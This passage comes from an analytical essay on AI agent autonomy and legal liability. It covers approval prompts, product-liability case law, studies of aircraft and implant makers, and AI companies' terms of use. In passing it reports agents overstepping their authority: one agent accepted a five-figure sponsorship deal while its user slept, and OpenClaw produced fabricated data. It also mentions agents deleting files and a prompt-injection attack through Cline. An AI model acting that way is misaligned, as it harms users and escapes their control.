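Several writers think human review already shifts liability. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that putting a "human in the loop" (a person who must check what an AI system does) shifts liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim the harm. It gives the example of a nurse who is blamed for missing a medical chatbot's dangerous recommendation. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024) instead proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

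Corporate documents are compatible with the view that companies adopted prompts and records to place blame. OpenAI tells its business customers that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome, and advises them to keep evidence of who authorised each consequential action. Microsoft recommends that Windows users understand the security implications before they enable an agent, though PC Gamer thought most of them couldn't. But a security team also needs to know who authorised what when it investigates a break-in. Prompts and records could be used to place blame, but the documents don't show that companies adopted them for that purpose.

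A maker also cannot be sure that the user will take the blame. Elish writes about public perceptions, not legal liability, and she notes that some accidents produce no moral crumple zone. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and the lawsuits were against the manufacturer.

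Experiments on blame have also had mixed results. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites one experiment in which people put less blame on the automated member of a driving team when both it and the human erred, and another in which participants blamed automated drivers more than human ones.

The wish to shift blame could even lead firms to give agents more autonomy. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) warns that firms can use an agent's autonomous reasoning as a defence against liability, and recommends strict liability to stop them. California's AB 316, approved in October 2025, already rules out the simplest version of this defence. Defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot rely on its autonomous operation as a defence in itself.

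A maker can also place blame on the user without approval prompts, by documenting a permissive default and leaving the user to tighten it. OpenClaw's "trusted operator" is, at least on paper, responsible for the settings. Both defaults could therefore make the user answerable, Google's through repeated approvals and OpenClaw's through a single decision at installation. This seriously weakens blame-placing as an explanation of the gap, because it can account for either default and so doesn't explain on its own why companies and volunteers chose differently.

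### Who planned the harmful step

How much a prompt helps the maker depends on how courts would divide responsibility. In *Acting with AI*, Yiheng Yao proposes that courts look at how the person and the agent divided the planning. Yao draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their individual plans fit into a shared one. Yao doesn't claim that an agent can truly share a plan, but uses the theory to find where the agent's course of action departed from what its user had authorised.

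| Division of planning | Closest existing legal model | Who tends to be liable |
|---|---|---|
| The person controls every step, as with a calculator | Ordinary product defects and failures to warn | The maker, if the tool is defective |
| The person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The maker or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
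| The agent recommends and the person carries it out | A professional relying on a consultant | The user, if the agent made its uncertainty clear; the maker, if the agent presented guesses as facts |
| The agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private purposes | The maker, under strict product liability |

To decide which of these applies, a court would examine the agent's log and ask four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? And did the agent cross a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for instance by doing something irreversible or legally binding?

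Yao applies this to a case that the *New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and accepted a sponsorship deal costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

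Buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way to reach the goal Heyneman had set, so the agent chose a bad means without changing the goal. We would need the log to know what permissions it had, but it clearly made a large financial commitment without asking him. People who hire an independent contractor are generally not liable for the contractor's methods. By analogy, asking for meetings should not make Heyneman liable for a five-figure sponsorship. The maker or deployer might be liable if it let the agent negotiate payments with no spending cap and no confirmation step.

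If the agent had messaged Heyneman the price and terms and he had pressed "approve", he would have knowingly accepted the means, and the loss would probably be his. One prompt could shift the $31,000 loss from the maker to the user, which gives the maker a reason to add it. Yao limits this effect by requiring that the user have a meaningful chance to check the commitment.

Heyneman might instead have switched the agent to an autonomous mode before going to bed. Under Yao's proposal, that choice could increase his share of the fault if it was informed and specific, but it would not cover every act with legal consequences. An OpenClaw user who never changed a permissive default has hardly made such a choice.

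These incentives exist only if courts reason this way. Yao calls the framework a proposal that nobody has yet tested against court decisions, and concedes that users may get used to confirmation prompts. Heyneman's loss was also purely financial, so a court might refuse compensation before it considered any question about planning.

Yao's account of existing products only partly supports the blame-placing explanation. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can require approval for technical risks, such as running commands or using the network. Yao sees a gap between those checks and the moments that matter most in law, such as making a large payment or publishing factual claims about someone. A maker concerned mainly with blame would have started with those moments. The consumer agents fit the explanation better, since ChatGPT Agent asks before sending email and Gemini Agent also asks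 before a purchase. But attackers would most like to trigger those same actions, so these checks also fit the security explanation.

### What each explanation predicts

All three explanations can be partly true, and some observations fit all of them. For example, autonomy should rise as models improve, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes causes fewer lawsuits, angry customers and occasions for blame. A change in the law is more informative if the technology and customers stay the same, and so is a change in customers if the law stays the same.

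The liability and blame-placing explanations are the hardest to separate because both depend on what courts do. Their predictions differ most on harm, because a maker that pays for accidents wants prompts that prevent them, while one that wants someone else to be responsible may accept prompts that users click through. The predictions below assume that each explanation operates alone.

| Situation | Liability sets autonomy | Security and demand set autonomy | Makers use autonomy to place blame |
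|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies under the same law | Similar defaults if their agents are equally risky and both companies can pay damages | Different defaults if their customers or their exposure to hostile text differ | Both obtain the user's authorisation at legally important steps, though the form may vary |
| One company over time, with the law unchanged | Autonomy rises only as expected damages per action fall | Autonomy rises as defences improve, or as customers tire of prompts | Prompts disappear once something else, such as an opt-in autonomous mode, records the user's consent |
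| Open-source code owned by a company | As cautious as the company's closed agents, unless the licence or the law shields open code | Permissive if it is meant for hobbyists, cautious if it is meant for businesses | Few prompts if the licence and set-up choices already make the user responsible |
| A change in the law | Defaults tighten when makers' liability expands and loosen when it shrinks | Little change, unless business customers alter their requirements | Prompts and records change to match what courts accept as authorisation, and harm may not fall |

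## What strict product liability did to aircraft, implants and other products

American law widened makers' liability for most of the twentieth century and then narrowed it for a few industries, and economists have studied how makers responded. A maker that faces more liability can redesign its product to be safer or stop selling it. An AI company can likewise make its agent ask for approval before each payment, or not offer an agent that can make payments. The legal explanation of the autonomy gap depends mainly on redesign, because companies do sell agents, and those agents differ from OpenClaw in how often they ask for approval.

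### How makers lost their defences

In the nineteenth century, Americans hurt by a carelessly made product could usually sue only whoever had sold it to them. *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916) changed that in New York, and other states followed. Donald MacPherson was thrown from his Buick when a wheel with defective wooden spokes collapsed. He had bought the car from a dealer, so Buick argued that it owed him no duty of care. The state's highest court held that a maker owes a duty of care to its product's users if it can foresee that the product will endanger them if carelessly made. MacPherson still had to show that Buick had been careless, which it had been by failing to inspect a wheel it bought from another company. Courts later extended the duty to bystanders, which is why the photographer whose archive was destroyed can sue an agent's maker she never dealt with.

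Makers could still limit what they owed through their contracts. In 1955 Claus Henningsen bought a new Plymouth for his wife, Helen. Days later the steering failed and she hit a brick wall. Fine print on the back of the purchase form limited the remedy to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to enforce that limit. The big carmakers all used the same form, so buyers could not get better terms elsewhere. The court also let Helen claim, though she had signed nothing, and did not require the couple to prove carelessness. Software licences tend to disclaim liability in similar words, but courts have been readier to enforce them, partly because the losses are usually financial.

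*Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963) took the rule out of contract law. William Greenman was using a combination power tool his wife had given him when a piece of wood flew out and hit him in the forehead. The maker argued that he had reported the breach of warranty too late. California's Supreme Court held that this didn't matter, because a maker is strictly liable when a defective product it puts on the market injures someone. In 1965 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, put a similar rule into section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Section 402A, which most states adopted, makes commercial sellers liable for harm caused by defective and unreasonably dangerous products, however careful the sellers were.

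The law on product design then moved partway back toward negligence. The *Restatement (Third)* of 1998 keeps strict liability for manufacturing defects, where an item leaves the factory different from its intended design. For a design defect, claimants must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. This is close to Hand's weighing of burden against risk, though some states use other tests. Every copy of a given version of OpenClaw has the same default, so a missing approval prompt would almost certainly be judged under the design-defect test.

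It is hard to tell from this history alone how liability affects products, because many other influences on accidents changed along with the law, as Helland and Tabarrok (2008) note in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*. Studies of sudden changes that affected some products but not others are more informative.

### Small aircraft

General aviation, civil flying outside the airlines, is the best-known case of makers leaving a market. American makers shipped 18,000 aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress. According to AIN's *Remembering GARA* (2024), Cessna decided in the mid-1980s to stop making piston-engined aircraft, and Piper had entered bankruptcy by 1991. Aircraft last for decades, and claimants could sue over any that a company had ever built. The industry's spending on claims and legal defence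 rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. In 1987, Beech, Cessna and Piper estimated their liability costs at $70,000 to $100,000 for each new aircraft.

That is a large sum for an aircraft that sold for an average of about $112,000 in 1990. But manufacturers were spreading the cost of lawsuits involving their many older aircraft across a small number of new sales, so the cost per new aircraft would have risen if sales fell for any reason. Besides liability, the reasons GAO lists for the fall in sales are recessions, higher fuel prices, the repeal of a tax credit, a glut of used aircraft and declining interest in flying as a hobby.

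Aviation experts told GAO that aircraft makers offered no important advances in safety features or technology in the 1980s, even as prices rose, although heavy liability might have been expected to make their products safer. Some demand shifted to kit aircraft, which amateurs assemble themselves. From 1989 to 1992, kits accounted for more new single-engine registrations than aircraft from traditional manufacturers did. This resembles the autonomy gap, because hobbyists were building for themselves what established companies had become reluctant to sell. However, GAO attributed the shift to the kits' lower prices, and liability was only part of what had made factory aircraft expensive.

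In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act (GARA), which barred most suits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Shipments had tripled to 2,816 by 2000. Cessna reopened its piston production lines, and the manufacturers' association reported that spending on research and development had risen by more than 150%. One large manufacturer told GAO that its open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. The strong economy could also have contributed to the growth in shipments, as could companies' new practice of buying shares in business jets. But jet-sharing does little to explain why shipments of piston aircraft grew fastest, nearly fourfold.

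The statute probably helped bring makers back. We can learn much less from it about how they designed new aircraft, because claimants could still sue over each one for its first 18 years.

Helland and Tabarrok used the same statute to study the behaviour of owners and pilots. They followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. A maker can do little to redesign an aircraft when it turns 18, so if accident rates change when the right to sue ends, the cause is likely to be how owners and pilots behave. After that right ended, the annual probability of an accident fell by about 11%, from a base of 0.74%. The estimate was nearly the same for aircraft whose makers were shielded as soon as the law passed in 1994 and for those that turned 18 later. When they repeated the analysis with a false passage date of 1987, the fall disappeared. A stricter comparison, between aircraft aged 17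 and 19, suggested a drop of about 15% but was too imprecise to be statistically significant. Tabarrok put the final published estimate at 13.6% in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013).

Owners retired old aircraft sooner, and pilots flew less at night, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans. Helland and Tabarrok interpret these changes as evidence of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. A user who could recover the value of lost files from an agent's maker would likewise have less reason to keep backups or leave approval prompts switched on. Liability could therefore lead makers to set stricter default limits on an agent's autonomy while making users more willing to loosen them.

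This result doesn't extend to bystanders. According to AVweb's *GARA*, people hurt on the ground can still sue the maker of an old aircraft, so the study cannot show what would happen if they lost that right. AVweb adds that the statute shifted liability towards pilots, owners and mechanics. Some of the extra care may have come from their fear of being sued rather than from losing their own right to sue.

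### A jaw implant with five cents' worth of plastic

In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American producer of implants for the jaw joint. Surgeons then found that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Facing many lawsuits, Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer used in the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont's total revenue from it was a few thousand dollars. Over ten years DuPont faced 651 suits and won every one that went to trial, at a cost of more than $40 million.

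DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implant. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning, which faced suits over silicone breast implants, withdrew too. In a survey from the time, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, and they gave fear of lawsuits as the main reason.

In *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2019) measured how liability risk affected invention by comparing patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so that the products that had failed would not determine the result. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices after 1990. The two groups had followed similar trends until then, and the decline grew as more suppliers withdrew. Applications to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for new implants also fell.

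The loss of supplies is the most likely reason that American firms patented fewer implants. They might instead have feared being sued themselves, or patients might have feared implants, so Galasso and Luo compared them with foreign firms, which sold in the same American market under the same liability law but had easier access to foreign materials. Implant patenting by American firms fell significantly even relative to patenting by the foreign firms. This comparison isolates the effect of liability better than most studies do.

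A simple model shows why a supplier leaves the market instead of charging more. Suppose the material costs nothing to make, implant makers buy a quantity 1 − p at price p, and the supplier expects legal costs of l per unit sold. The supplier maximises (p − l)(1 − p) by setting a price of (1 + l)/2, at which it sells (1 − l)/2. A small legal cost raises the price and reduces sales. Once l reaches 1, the most any buyer would pay, sales fall to zero. Because l includes the cost of defending suits, it can be high even for a supplier that expects to win them all.

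Galasso and Luo expect this kind of trouble where harm is hard to predict and the firms that build the final product are small enough to go bankrupt, and they mention artificial intelligence as a natural setting for it. The developer of the model underlying OpenClaw is in DuPont's position. It has far more money than a volunteer project, so a claimant would seek compensation from it first. If it feared such claims, it could refuse to let outside agents use its model. Anthropic's restrictions on OpenClaw had part of that effect, whatever the reason for them.

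But implants brought in a negligible share of the polymer companies' revenue, so they lost almost nothing by leaving. Agents are a large and growing use of AI models, so a developer would give up a lot by leaving that market. The agent's maker could also switch to a Chinese model, much as foreign implant firms found other suppliers, or to a model that users run on their own machines.

In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from liability if they take no part in designing or making the devices. Implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo offer this timing only as an illustration, but it suggests that if liability discourages innovation, the effect may persist after the law changes.

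### When liability leads to more invention

Other studies have found the opposite effect. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. At low to moderate liability costs, firms with higher costs did more research and introduced more new products. The relationship reversed only at very high costs. For the average firm, liability raised research spending relative to the firm's size by 15%. The link was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, as one would expect if firms were worried about claims over design. However, the study compared firms at roughly one time, so it does not isolate the effect of liability well. For example, firms that launch many untried products might do more research and also pay more for insurance.

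The evidence from medical malpractice is more convincing. Between 1985 and 2005, many states capped the damages that patients could win for losses such as pain and suffering. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) found that medical device patenting fell by roughly 14% in those states, whereas it should have risen if liability generally discouraged invention. The fall was largest in fields where patients often sue, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and small and statistically insignificant in dentistry and optics. Patents for non-medical measuring instruments did not change, so a general decline in those states is an unlikely cause. States choose whether to pass such laws, so the caps and the fall could still have coincided for some other reason, but these checks make that less likely.

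These caps protected doctors, and they reduced device makers' incentive to invent by changing which devices doctors wanted to buy. In Galasso and Luo's model, a device is worth b − r × H to a doctor, where b is the benefit to the patient, r is the risk of a bad outcome and H is the doctor's loss from a dispute. If H is 1, a powerful device with b = 0.8 and r = 0.5 is worth 0.3, and a safer one with b = 0.6 and r = 0.2 is worth 0.4, so the doctor prefers the safer device. If a cap lowers H to 0.4, the powerful device is worth 0.6 and the safer one 0.52, so the doctor switches. Whether invention rises or falls overall depends on whether the added demand for powerful devices outweighs the lost demand for safer ones, and in the American data the lost demand seems to have mattered more.

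A business that has to pay for its agent's mistakes faces much the same choice. The malpractice study is therefore good evidence that liability can affect a product's design through its buyers. It also suggests that makers could respond by limiting agents' autonomy or by inventing better safeguards, such as reversible deletion. With better safeguards, a business might let its agents do more alone.

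### Device makers under suit

*Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), the newest of these studies, follows 45 leading medical device firms from 1995 to 2020. Patients sued sixteen of them in mass litigation, meaning large groups of federal cases that a panel of judges combines before trial. During the litigation, which typically lasted seven years, a sued firm's yearly chance of applying to the FDA to sell a new product in the affected category fell by about 40%, from 37% to roughly 22%. Rivals in the same category also slowed down, by about half as much.

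About two years after the litigation ended, the firms were again introducing new products in these categories at their earlier rate. Their patenting did not fall, and their other product lines did not suffer. According to people in the industry, firms may hold back improvements during litigation because claimants could use a redesign as evidence that the original was defective. An agent maker facing a lawsuit over a missing approval prompt might hesitate to add one for the same reason.

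There is some evidence that products also became safer. During litigation, a larger share of firms' patents concerned safety. Problems later reported with devices introduced during and after litigation were less likely to involve death or injury. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so they could not calculate the risk per use. Doctors may also have stopped giving the devices to their sickest patients.

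Whatever leads to a lawsuit might also slow a firm's new products, so Galasso and Luo used two features of the law that made suits more or less likely for unrelated reasons. The first was the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that devices which had passed the FDA's strictest review were largely exempt from claims under state law. Suits over those devices then declined. The second was a reporting programme through which the FDA received 5.8 million reports of device problems between 1999 and 2019 without publishing them. Only reports in the public database predicted lawsuits. Both comparisons confirmed that litigation slows new products.

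The hidden reports are relevant to agents too, because a maker may face little legal risk if nobody outside the company can see how often its product fails. Many agent failures become public only because a user describes them online, as Yue did.

### From injured patients to deleted email

Most of the claims in these studies involved death or bodily injury, while most of the harm from agents so far has been to data, money and accounts. Compensation for pain and suffering is a large part of many injury awards, but a deleted inbox would rarely justify any. DuPont's legal costs were about $61,000 per suit, and hardly anyone would bring a case that expensive over a $5,000 loss.

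These victims also have less legal protection. Section 402A covers only physical harm to people and property, though the EU's 2024 product liability directive also covers some destroyed data. Most agent makers may therefore face the low to moderate liability that Viscusi and Moore linked to more innovation, rather than the kind of risk that drove DuPont out of implants.

However, a single software flaw can harm many people on the same day. If an attack like the one through Cline emptied bank accounts, lawyers could combine the claims, and the maker would be in a position much more like Vitek's. A company could worry about a rare but ruinous case even while ordinary complaints cost it almost nothing.

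Redesign is also far easier for an agent than for an aircraft or a heart valve. A company can add an approval prompt to every copy of a hosted agent in one update, without a factory or a clinical trial, and can remove it just as quickly. Because it can reduce its risk so easily, it has less reason to leave the market. If liability does control autonomy, defaults should shift within months of a change in the law, whereas implant patents took years to recover. But none of these studies measured anything quite like a default. They counted patents, new products, shipments and accidents, and a company could add approval prompts without changing its patents, new products or shipments.

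## Software disclaimers, and how far corporate and open-source agents differ in law

Disclaimers like the one that failed to protect a carmaker in *Henningsen* still protect most software companies. This is a problem for the legal explanation of the autonomy gap. Companies that make agents disclaim responsibility about as thoroughly as open-source projects do, so the two have nearly the same legal position towards their own users. They differ more in their liability to people who are not their users, and most of all in how easily a claimant can find them and collect from them.

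### How software kept its disclaimers

American sales law comes largely from the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that nearly every state has enacted with local changes. When a merchant sells goods, the Code adds an implied warranty of merchantability, a promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller knows that the buyer wants the goods for a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgement, the Code also adds a warranty of fitness for that purpose.

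Section 2-316 lets the seller remove both promises. Terms.Law's *The Legal Limits of Disclaiming Warranties* (2025) explains that a written disclaimer of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous. This is why software licences print so much text in capital letters. In most states, the phrase "as is" usually works instead.

Section 2-719 lets the seller limit the buyer to a repair or a refund, and exclude consequential damages, meaning losses that follow from a defect, such as lost profits. An exclusion is invalid if it is unconscionable, or grossly unfair. Under *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 2-719*, which follows the model text, courts presume that a limit on consequential damages is unconscionable if a consumer product injures someone, but not if the loss is commercial. Buyers also regain the Code's ordinary remedies if the limited remedy fails "of its essential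 purpose", for instance because the seller never repairs the product. Courts disagree about whether the exclusion of consequential damages then becomes invalid too, according to FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements*.

For years it was unclear whether a licence inside a sealed box could bind the buyer. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that it could. Matthew Zeidenberg had bought ProCD's database, compiled from over 3,000 telephone directories, and resold the listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. The court held that he had accepted the licence by using the software after a chance to read the terms and return the product. Such licences bind buyers unless they are objectionable on grounds that apply to any contract.

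The judges in Zeidenberg's case clearly had disclaimers in mind, though the case wasn't about one. They wrote that sellers who could not enforce their terms would owe consequential damages that "would drive prices through the ceiling". Unlike the court in *Henningsen*, they expected competition between sellers to protect consumers.

### A bid that was $1.95 million too low

The leading case on software disclaimers involved a mistake that an AI agent could easily make. In December 1993 M.A. Mortenson, a building contractor, used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work on a Seattle hospital. The program allegedly failed 19 times in one day with the message "Abort: Cannot find alternate". Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then discovered that it had bid about $1.95 million less than it intended. The bid was for $70 million, according to ENR's *Liability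 Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, so the error was a little under 3%.

Timberline had known about a bug since May. In an internal memo, it listed four conditions that triggered the bug and concluded that it did not seem to be a major problem. Some other customers who hit the bug had received a newer version. These facts might have made a fairly strong negligence case, but the licence capped Timberline's liability at the fee Mortenson had paid for the software.

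Mortenson argued that it had never seen the licence, which Timberline had printed on the disk pouches and inside the manuals, and that its purchase order contained no cap on Timberline's liability. In *M.A. Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington held that Mortenson had accepted the terms by using the program, whether or not anyone had read them. The court also held that the cap was not unconscionable. Mortenson was an experienced buyer, and a hidden defect discovered after the sale does not make a standard term unfair, especially with "an innovative product such as software". Justice Sanders dissented, arguing that the parties had completed their contract before the licence arrived.

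The trial judge had remarked that the ruling might have been different in 1985. By 1997 such licences were so common that custom had become an argument for enforcing them. The court's reasoning would help the maker of an AI agent, because an agent is newer and less predictable than a bidding program. A survey of state law by the law firm Watt Tieder still cites the case for the rule that Washington courts let parties divide risk as they choose.

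### Losses of money alone

Users who cannot recover under their contract may sue in negligence instead, but the economic loss rule often stops them. In its usual form, the rule bars negligence claims for purely financial loss when the claimant has a contract with the defendant that covers the matter. Miller Nash's *Washington Supreme Court Announces the Death of Contracts* describes Washington's old position as one where, "if nothing broke and no one bled", the contract settled who owed what. Courts adopted the rule partly to stop people from avoiding their contract's terms by relabeling a contract claim as negligence.

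Variant's *Liability Considerations for Agent Developers in Crypto* (2025), an investment firm's guide for developers, describes how a disclaimer protected a developer in *Singh v. Illusory Systems*. Hackers had taken $186 million from the Nomad Bridge, a cryptocurrency service, and a user named Singh brought a class action against its developer for negligence. The court dismissed the claim because the terms of use covered the dispute. Singh had agreed to use the service "as is" and at his "sole risk", and could not recover for hacks by third parties.

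The rule has become less predictable in some states. In *Donatelli v. D.R. Strong Consulting Engineers*, a couple sued an engineering firm after the preliminary approval for dividing their land expired. Their contract capped the firm's liability at $2,500 or its fees, whichever was greater. The Washington court that had ruled against Mortenson voted 5 to 4 to let their negligence claims continue, JD Supra reported. It split 5 to 4 again in striking down a clause that gave the buyers of a custom-built home one year to bring any claim, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Supreme Court Finds a One-Year Contractual Limitations Period to Be Substantively Unconscionable* (2023). Neither case involved software, but both suggest an individual may do better than a national contractor against a one-sided term.

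Many courts apply the rule against negligence claims for purely financial loss even when the parties have no contract, while others apply it only where a contract exists. Variant points out that agents weaken this defence in the courts that require a contract. Suppose a user's personal agent hires a trading agent, which loses the user's money by sending it to the wrong place. The user may never have agreed to anything with the trading agent's developer. As agents deal more freely with one another, their developers will more often face claims from people who have not accepted their terms.

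### What users of agents agree to

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, one of the most common open-source licences. Anyone may use, copy, change and sell the code. The authors provide it "as is", without any warranty, and accept no liability for claims or damages, whether in contract, tort or otherwise.

One user's complaint led Steinberger to invoke these terms, but it did not test their validity. According to Claw Times, citing a Business Insider report, the user spent more than eight hours setting up OpenClaw to work on confidential board documents, then several more correcting fabricated data and wrong calculations. The user asked for a refund, and Steinberger offered $0, the amount the user had paid. "I felt generous," he wrote on X. "Rounded up to zero." When a commenter objected that many jurisdictions provide remedies for damages, he pointed to the licence.

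The commenter had a point, since the user lost time and not the price. But customers of a corporate agent would do only slightly better. The table compares the MIT licence with OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for American consumers, the agent clauses in its *Service terms* (2026), and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

| | OpenClaw | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None | None | None |
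| Most the maker agrees to pay | Nothing | Fees for the past 12 months or $100, whichever is greater, and nothing for lost data or profits | Fees for the past six months or $100, whichever is greater |
| Who must cover the maker's losses if others sue (an indemnity) | Nobody | Business users only | Every user |
| User's duty to supervise | None | Provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences | Confirm the accuracy of actions independently before relying on them |

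Both companies also make users responsible for what the agent does on their behalf, including purchases in OpenAI's case. OpenAI tells users to monitor their accounts and report errors promptly to the bank or payment provider. In April 2026 Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI agents to owe their users duties of loyalty, compared these consumer terms with those for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. It found that all four companies shifted the risk to the user, and that paying for a subscription made no material difference. Google capped its liability at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees.

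These caps greatly weaken a company's legal reason to protect its users. In the earlier example, a prompt that cost users a dollar per job removed a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5,000, so it would save a company liable for the whole loss $5 per job. But a subscriber who pays Google $20 a month could recover at most $240, so the prompt saves Google only 24 cents per job. If users would pay a dollar more per job for an agent without the prompt, Google should drop it. So fear of users' claims can hardly explain why Gemini Agent asks before deleting their email, unless Google expects courts to reject the cap.

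Even $240 overstates what a company should expect to pay, because few people would pursue a claim that small. OpenAI requires users to resolve disputes through individual arbitration and bars them from joining class actions, unless they opt out of arbitration within 30 days. They can still go to small claims court. The MIT licence has no arbitration clause or class action ban, and it doesn't require users to cover the authors' losses, so on paper Anthropic has more contractual protection than Steinberger had.

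OpenAI does accept one larger risk by agreeing to cover business customers against claims that the output they use infringes someone's intellectual property, unless they disabled or ignored its safety features. This promise covers only intellectual property. If it also covered an agent's actions, with the same exception, deployers would have a strong reason to leave approval prompts on.

The user's duty to supervise fits the idea that makers use approval prompts to place blame on users, but it also shows that makers can do that without prompts. A company could ship an agent that runs unattended and rely on its terms to make the user responsible. OpenAI has such terms, yet ChatGPT Agent still typically asks before sending email, so the prompts probably serve some other purpose as well.

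Nvidia relied largely on terms and warnings when it let people try OpenClaw at its GTC conference. In its guide to the demonstration, Nvidia provides everything "AS IS" and makes participants solely responsible for their configuration and any accounts they connect. It warns that the agent might delete files or send messages "without explicit approval". So one of the world's richest companies was willing to offer people an agent that might act without asking. But it also told them to use a clean machine with no personal data and to connect only test accounts, which left much less to go wrong than in Yue's inbox.

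According to Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026), OpenClaw users often accept a company's terms as well as the MIT licence, because commercial AI models come with their own. If an agent using such a model deletes the wrong files, a user seeking compensation may have to overcome two disclaimers.

### Strangers and consumers

No disclaimer protects a corporate or open-source maker from claims by a third party, such as the photographer whose archive an agent destroyed. The Seventh Circuit observed in *ProCD* that contracts "generally affect only their parties", and added that someone who found the disks on the street would not be bound by the licence.

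A claimant could bring a product claim against a company, but would need to show that a volunteer developer was careless. This difference matters little if the claim is about a missing approval prompt, because the test for a design defect is so close to negligence.

If a third party sued Anthropic over what a user's agent did, the company could demand that the user cover the cost, because every consumer agrees in advance to indemnify it. An OpenClaw user makes no such promise. But few of Anthropic's consumers could pay a large award, so the indemnity would do little to protect the company from the largest claims.

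Consumer law limits companies more than it limits volunteers. *Exclusion or modification of warranties*, Vermont's version of section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, prevents sellers and manufacturers from enforcing disclaimers of implied warranties, or limits on the remedies for breaching them, in sales of new consumer goods and services. A volunteer who gives software away is not obviously a seller, and the Code implies a warranty of merchantability only when a merchant makes a sale. Volunteers may therefore have no implied warranty to disclaim.

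American consumer law has a patchy effect even on companies. The federal Magnuson-Moss Act stops a seller that gives a written warranty from disclaiming all implied warranties, but Terms.Law notes that the Act covers tangible products, and the AI companies give no written warranty. It is unclear whether the Code applies to a hosted agent, which looks more like a service than a sale of goods. In *Mortenson*, the court applied the Code to software because both sides agreed that it should. OpenAI and Anthropic concede in their terms that some jurisdictions will not enforce every limit, and European law goes further and forbids makers to contract out of product liability.

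A volunteer's disclaimer may be weaker than a company's in one respect, because users may never have agreed to it. Courts generally enforce online terms when users click a button beside a notice that clicking means agreement, according to Variant, and companies can easily add this step when people open an account. Free software often has no such step. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to bind people who had downloaded a free program to terms that appeared below the download button, where they might not have seen them. OpenClaw's project page lets people install the software by pasting a single command, and places the licence notice at the bottom. A user who never saw the licence could argue that no contract existed. If that argument succeeded, the disclaimer would not apply and, in some states, neither would the economic loss rule, though the user would still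 have to prove negligence.

### Finding someone who can pay

A company has assets, an address and a legal department that must respond to a claim. OpenClaw's project page lists hundreds of contributors, many identified only by username. A claimant suing a project with no organisation behind it would have to find out who wrote the faulty code and prove that this person was careless, and might then find that they lived abroad and owned very little. This practical difference is probably larger than any difference in the law. It was smaller for OpenClaw than for most projects, because people knew who Steinberger was and that he had sold a company.

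The legal difference between corporate and open-source agents has since narrowed further, because the OpenClaw Foundation now holds the software's copyright and would be an obvious defendant. In August 2026 the software still ran tools directly on the user's machine unless the user had set up an isolated environment. If exposure to lawsuits strongly affected this default, the foundation should have chosen a more cautious one than a lone programmer would. The foundation may have kept the old default because users expected it, or because it trusted the same MIT licence to protect against claims.

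Companies can also build products on OpenClaw's code, as Microsoft did with Microsoft Scout, an agent for businesses. OpenClaw says Scout comes with "enterprise-grade security and controls". If a flaw in OpenClaw's code causes Scout to harm someone, Microsoft may have to pay and would have little chance of recovering the money from the foundation, because the MIT licence disclaims liability to Microsoft too. Microsoft therefore has a legal reason to restrict code that the foundation ships with fewer limits.

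Corporate and open-source developers also differ in their exposure to regulators. A state attorney general or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue a company for deceiving or unfairly harming consumers, whatever its users have agreed to. The FTC's main consumer protection statute generally does not cover genuine non-profits, though state attorneys general can act against them.

### Volunteers in court

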